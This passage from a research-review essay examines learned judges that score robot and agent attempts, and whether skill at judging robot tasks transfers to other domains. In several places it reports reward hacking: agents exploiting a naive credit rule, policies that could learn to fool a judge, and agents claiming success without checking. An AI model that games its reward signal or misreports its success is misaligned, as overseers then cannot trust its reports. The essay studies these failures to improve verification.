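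The experiment doesn't compare false positives and false negatives quite fairly, because the researchers set the false rewards as a share of the map and the missing rewards as a share of the subgoals. The same percentage can therefore mean many more false positives than false negatives. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks, with very rare rewards and long sequences of steps, may exaggerate the harm. Their remedy gives a reward only once, only above a high threshold, and gives less if the judge has been passing that instruction often. It tripled one agent's score in a grid world but reduced the same agent's score in Crafter, a survival game, by 15 percent.

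A judge can be too strict. One that always answers "no" has no false positives, but a robot learns nothing from it. Demo2Reward's search kept finding wordings that made the judge behave this way, so Demo2Reward ran the search ten times from different starting points and kept the best result.

### Whether filtering and ranking are safer

Defenders of learned judges can reply that many laboratories use them only to filter recordings or rank finished policies. Neither use involves the search for high scores that Wan and colleagues warn about, so a failure that fools the judge would have to arise by chance.

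*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can work well. A video model that predicts the results of a robot's movements generated 500 imaginary attempts at each task. A judge picked out the successes, and the policy imitated those along with its real successes. When a person labelled 40 attempts, the judge's yes-or-no answers had passed 8 of the 18 failures. The researchers therefore accepted an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which they report greatly reduced the false positives. After two rounds, average success on five real tasks, such as scooping nuts and drawing a circle, had risen from 46 to 87 percent, compared with 75 percent for imitating real successes alone. They didn't train a policy without the stricter threshold, so how much it contributed to the gain is unknown.

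A high threshold helps only if the judge gives its false positives lower scores than real successes. In one set of drawer attempts, Robometer gave a success probability above 0.6 to 89 percent of wrong-drawer failures and 73 percent of successes. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would still have kept a larger share of those failures than of the successes.

The effect of filtering also accumulates over repeated rounds. Suppose a filter passes 80 percent of right-drawer and wrong-drawer attempts and 20 percent of the rest, and each new policy produces attempts in the same proportions as those that passed. Starting from the shares in the drawer example, wrong-drawer failures would rise from 14 percent of attempts to 29 percent after one round and 40 percent after two. Guo and colleagues derive their method as an approximation to reinforcement learning, with the same exponential weights as in the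 drawer analysis. The pressure on a judge thus depends more on how many rounds the procedure runs and how much new behaviour the policy can try than on whether it is called filtering or training.

Ranking a fixed set of attempts avoids this feedback, and on RRM-Bench-1K every attempt in Robometer's top tenth was a success. But attempts that the judge overrates still collect at the top of the ranking. When Luo and colleagues had Robometer rank 20,992 drawer attempts, 13 of the top 16 had opened the wrong drawer.

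## Whether judging robot tasks leads to judging tasks in general

To judge a robot, a model has to work out from an instruction what should be true at the end, and then look for evidence that it is. Checking whether a coding agent has fixed a bug, or a shopping agent has bought the right shoes, involves the same work. It is therefore tempting to think that progress in judging robots will lead to progress in judging everything else. That could mean three different things:

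- One method works in many domains. People can use the same procedure to get verdicts on robots, code and medical records, perhaps with a different model for each.
- One model works in many domains, without further training for each.
- Training a judge on robot attempts improves its verdicts on tasks that have nothing to do with robots.

Robot tasks are a route to general verification only if training a model to judge them makes it better at judging other tasks. Success across many kinds of tasks isn't enough to show this, because a method or model could achieve it without having learned anything from robots.

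### One method in many domains

When a language model grades an attempt, it computes a probability for every possible grade, but most programs keep only the grade it writes down. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, instead take the average of all the grades, weighted by their probabilities. In this invented case, a model grades two attempts at the red-cup task from 1 to 5:

| Ending | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most probable grade | Average |
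|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in the middle of the plate | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Cup balanced on the rim | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.6 |

A judge that reports the most probable grade would call this a tie, while the averages separate the two. The researchers also use a finer scale with $G = 20$ grades, ask the model $K$ times, and split the question into $C$ criteria. The full score is

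$$R = \text{mean}_{c,k}\Big(\sum_{g} \phi(g)\,p_{c,k}(g)\Big)$$

where $p_{c,k}(g)$ is the probability of grade $g$ for criterion $c$ on the $k$-th try, and $\phi(g)$ is the grade's value as a number. The mean covers all $C \times K$ answers.

They measured the effect of each refinement on Terminal-Bench V2, where AI agents do tasks by typing commands into a computer. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to score a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task. Finer grades raised its accuracy from 73.1 to 77.5 percent, and asking it 16 times instead of once raised accuracy from 74.7 to 77.5 percent. The three criteria were whether the agent had met every requirement, whether the output had the right form, and whether the logs were free of errors. Accuracy was 75 to 76 percent with any one criterion and 78.3 percent with all three combined.

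These gains are modest, but the method also eliminates ties. In one task, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its result, and the failed attempt never compared the two queries on the original database. Over 100 repetitions, a judge that gave each attempt one of five grades preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. Averaging over 20 grades gave the correct attempt the better score 77 times and the failed one 23 times. If coin tosses had broken the first judge's ties, it would have picked the correct attempt about 56 times.

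The main use of the scores is to choose the best of several attempts:

| Benchmark (July 2026) | Attempts per task | Average success of one attempt | Success after choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 (command line) | Five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | One each by three models | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| MedAgentBench (simulated patient records) | Five by Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.2% | 73.3% |

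A perfect judge would have reached 92.1 percent on Terminal-Bench and 84.4 percent on SWE-Bench, so the method captured about 38 percent of the possible gain on the first and about 25 percent on the second. Always using the best of the three models would have given 76.8 percent on SWE-Bench, so the method's practical benefit there is small.

For robots, the task was to say which of two videos showed more progress. With Qwen 3.6 35B, a general vision-language model, the method was right on 87.4 percent of 500 pairs from RoboReward's benchmark, compared with 70.8 percent when the same model reported single grades. With the method, Qwen also beat two judges trained on robot recordings, RoboReward 8B (81.4 percent) and Robometer (78.8 percent), though it was more than four times as large as either and evaluated each pair eight times.

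The other robot results are less convincing. Kwok and colleagues report that their averaging cut RoboReward 8B's grading error from 1.11 to 0.72. But RoboReward's developers had measured an error of 0.665 without it, so some of the improvement may come from an unusually high baseline error. The method's progress scores also followed time closely on robot videos, but so would a score based only on elapsed time. On Terminal-Bench, the scores rose almost as steadily in failed attempts (a rank correlation of 0.77 with time) as in successful ones (0.85).

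The score also sped up reinforcement learning. Without the score, a robot policy needed about 1.8 times as many steps to reach the same success rate on a simulated task with a ketchup bottle. Final success was 76 percent with the score and 69 percent without. A language model learning mathematics with GRPO needed about 10 percent fewer steps with the score. GRPO can learn even from questions where every answer is wrong, because the score still separates better reasoning from worse.

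In both experiments, however, the researchers added the judge's score to the true reward instead of replacing it. The policies were also learning from real success, so the results don't show how well the judge would work as the only reward.

This is good evidence that the same method can judge both code and robot tasks. It is weaker evidence that the same model can, because Gemini judged the code, Qwen judged the robots, and people wrote separate criteria for each domain.

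### One model in many domains

Some companies now sell models built to give verdicts, and TypeSafe AI, Perplexity and OpenAI have each released one. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), which compares these decision models, describes them as taking a question and a context and returning probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, they return a single number between 0 and 1.

In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used TypeSafe AI's Jev 1.13 on two quite different kinds of task. In ALFWorld, an agent does household tasks in a text-based world, such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet. In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated online shop for a product with the right options and price. After each attempt, Jev receives the log and estimates the probability that each step made progress. The researchers didn't train Jev for either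 environment.

The estimate $p$ for a step then becomes a credit:

$$c = \frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\, 0.1)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the estimates for all steps in a group of attempts at the same task. If both are 0.3, a step with an estimate of 0.9 gets a credit of +2, and one with an estimate of 0.03 gets −0.9. The training algorithm adds a multiple of this credit to the step's ordinary advantage. The credit helps most at the start of training, when all attempts at a task often fail. In the first round, all eight attempts failed for 9 of 16 household tasks and 14 of 16 shopping tasks.

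The table shows success rates for a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The GraphGPO algorithm already credits individual steps by comparing attempts that pass through related situations.

| Training (December 2026) | Household, familiar rooms | Household, new rooms | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with Jev | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
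| GraphGPO with Jev | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

These are large gains over plain GRPO, and a simple rule for giving credit did not produce them. When Fan and colleagues gave credit to any valid step that had an effect and wasn't a repeat, the agent learned to keep looking around and checking its inventory, which satisfies the rule but gets nothing done. After 60 rounds, the agent trained with this rule succeeded in 11 percent of familiar rooms, compared with 37 percent for plain GRPO and 72 percent with Jev, in one run of each.

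But the last line of each log gives the outcome, so Jev only had to work out which steps deserved credit for it, which is a different skill from verifying success. The scores did not simply repeat the outcome, since a step without effect scored the same in successful and failed attempts.

The household formula also had to be changed for the shopping environment. Untrained shopping agents mostly buy the wrong product, so purchases got low scores and searches got high ones, and the agent learned to browse more and buy less. The researchers fixed this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases.

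Both environments also describe their state in words. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev and more than 20 other models on 11,257 examples from ten areas, and found that decision models do best when the evidence is explicit and worse when a decision needs background knowledge or well-calibrated uncertainty. The log entry "you put the cup on the plate" is explicit evidence, but a picture of a cup just above the plate may not be.

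### A general model that checks a robot's movements

One way to help a general model with physical scenes is to turn the geometry into numbers. In *RoboVerify*, Liu, Kwok and colleagues (2026) have a language model control a robot arm through a series of short movements. (This team is separate from the one behind PRIMO R1.) Each round works as follows:

1. The model proposes five movements from the same situation, and measures the scene separately for each.
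2. A program pools the measurements. For each proposal it computes how far the gripper would move, how wide it would open and which measured points are nearest.
3. The same model, without access to the reasoning behind the proposals, checks them against these numbers and picks one.

The model was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is much cheaper to run than the leading models. On a real two-armed robot, it had to put a roof block on two cubes, fold a T-shirt, and find a named object and put it in a basket. Its average success rate rose from 20.8 percent with one proposal per round to 75.0 percent with five proposals and the check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 79.2 percent with one proposal. The percentages fit 24 trials per method, in which case GPT-6 Astra succeeded in one more trial than DeepSeek did with five proposals and the check.

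The simulated tests are larger. They start from 520 failures, or moments just before a failure, of a policy from Physical Intelligence. The cheap model completed the interrupted step in 19.8 percent of cases alone and 46.0 percent with the check, compared with 51.4 percent for Astra. On a subset of 120 cases, the researchers separated the parts of the method:

| Method (November 2026) | Success |
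|---|---|
| One proposal | 17.5% |
| Five proposals, random choice | 20.0% |
| Five proposals, model chooses without the computed numbers | 32.5% |
| Five proposals, model chooses with the numbers | 44.2% |

The extra proposals are almost no help without a judge, and the numbers account for about half of what the judge adds. Small improvements in each choice also compound over a long task. If each round goes well with probability $q$, then $n$ rounds all go well with probability $q^n$. The researchers estimate $q$ at 0.943 without the check and 0.983 with it, so the chance that 20 rounds all go well rises from 31 to 71 percent with the check.

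RoboVerify judges proposed movements, while the simulators' own tests determine whether the task succeeded. RoboVerify shows that a general model can make useful judgments about robots without training on robot failures. For robots to be a route to general verification, transfer would have to go the other way, from judging robot tasks to judging tasks in general.

### Agents that invent their own tasks

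Virtual worlds have needed general judges for some time, because when an agent thinks up its own tasks, nobody can write a test for each one beforehand.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to propose tasks in the block-building game Minecraft and write programs to carry them out. A second copy of GPT-4 received the player's state as text, judged whether the task was done, and suggested a correction if it wasn't. Without this judge, the agent discovered 73 percent fewer kinds of item. The judge sometimes missed a success, for instance by not counting spider string in the inventory as evidence that the player had beaten a spider.

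*OMNI* (2023) called for a "universal reward function" that could evaluate whether any task was complete. It used a language model to write code for each new task. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended this by also writing the simulated world, such as an obstacle course or ball game, along with a reward for learning the task and a separate test of success. For "run forward", the reward might depend on speed and the test on distance. The agent doesn't train on the test, so it has less opportunity to exploit it.

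The team wanted to use a vision-language model as the judge but found the models of 2024 too inaccurate, so they used generated code instead. In a study with 50 participants, the code agreed with people 72.7 percent of the time. An archive of self-made tasks that relies on these verdicts will therefore include quite a few tasks the agent never mastered.

By December 2025, Google DeepMind was using a Gemini model to judge videos of its agent SIMA 2, which plays 3D games through the screen, keyboard and mouse (SIMA Team, 2025, *SIMA 2*). Another Gemini model sets a task, the agent attempts it, and the judge scores the video from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The scoring instructions cover whether the agent finished the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. The team adjusted these instructions to match human preferences on a small set of recordings. The agent then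 trains on its own scored attempts.

The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. The agent at first passed less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks and eventually passed all of them. The same judge supplied both the rewards and the final scores, which weakens this evidence because a policy that had learned to fool the judge would show the same improvement. Better evidence comes from a separate trial in which people gave the agent instructions for advancing through the game. After self-training on tasks that Gemini had set, it got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour.

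The team also trained the agent in city scenes produced by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds, and the agent's scores improved on most tasks in natural landscapes too. So a general judge can support learning across many invented tasks, but the judge learned nothing from them because only the agent was being trained.

### Whether robot training improves other verdicts

A limited search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no experiment that trained a judge on robot success questions and tested it outside robotics. NVIDIA's training for Cosmos-Reason1 included some questions about task completion, but its tests covered only the physical world.

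Training a model to judge robot tasks could plausibly help it judge other tasks. A simulator can produce any number of attempts with known outcomes, including near misses, such as when a robot never lets go of the cup it was supposed to put down. A model that learns from these to check every condition before answering "yes" might also notice that a coding agent never ran its tests. Judges of robot tasks often mark failures as successes, and agents often claim success without checking. If these errors have a common cause, practice in judging robot tasks could reduce both.

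The closest evidence suggests that learning to judge robot tasks does not lead to judging tasks in general. Chen's robot training gave RoboJev no advantage over its base model on new laboratories and robots, and in *FailBench* several specialised judges did worse than the models they came from. If the skill doesn't transfer to a new laboratory, it seems unlikely to transfer to tasks without robots, such as editing a spreadsheet. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar problem in text-based judges. Judges trained on the steps of mathematical solutions did worse outside their training domain than ordinary prompted models.

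SIMA 2 is a more distant comparison. After being trained to act in games, it scored 8 percent lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15 percent lower on a mathematics test and 20 percent lower on a science test. The team considers these losses modest, but learning to judge may have quite different effects from learning to act.

So far, general models have mostly helped train robot judges, rather than the reverse. Chen labeled 10,216 of RoboJev's training recordings using verdicts on which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with high confidence. RoboReward used GPT-5 mini in a similar way. A robot judge trained this way partly learns to copy verdicts that general models can already give, so it is less likely to teach a general model something new. Labels from simulators or from people who were in the room would be better.

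None of this rules out transfer. Most robot judges learned from a narrow range of recordings, and a habit of careful checking could carry over even if the ability to recognise a half-closed gripper doesn't. An experiment could separate these possibilities by training copies of one model on equally large sets of yes-or-no questions, with the same rewards:

| Training questions | Purpose |
|---|---|
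| Did the robot do its task? | Tests the claim itself |
| Other questions about the same videos, such as whether the cup is left of the plate | Controls for practice with video and with the answer format |
| Did the coding agent do its task? | Shows whether practice at judging helps whatever the domain |
| None | Gives the starting point |

Each copy would then judge naturally occurring successes and failures on new robots and in coding, online shopping, medical records and the use of ordinary computer programs. The claim would gain support if, in the domains without robots, the copy trained to judge robot success beat both the untrained model and the copy trained on other questions about the same videos. If the two copies trained on robot videos improved equally, the benefit would come from the videos or the format, not from learning to judge.

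If the copy trained on code improved at judging shopping and medical-records tasks as much as the robot copy did, judging would be a skill that transfers. But laboratories would have little reason to teach it with robot tasks, because code is much quicker to test. Robot tasks would need to teach something that code doesn't, such as how to judge from incomplete evidence.

Accuracy on recordings would not be enough, given what happened with the wrong drawer. The researchers should also use each copy as the reward for a new agent, in a domain where a hidden test can measure how often the agent really succeeds. They would need several training runs per copy and a large test. With 2,000 attempts per domain and accuracy near 75 percent, the difference between two copies has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, or less if the copies tend to make the same mistakes. A gain of four points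 is therefore unlikely to be chance, though a gain of one point could easily be.
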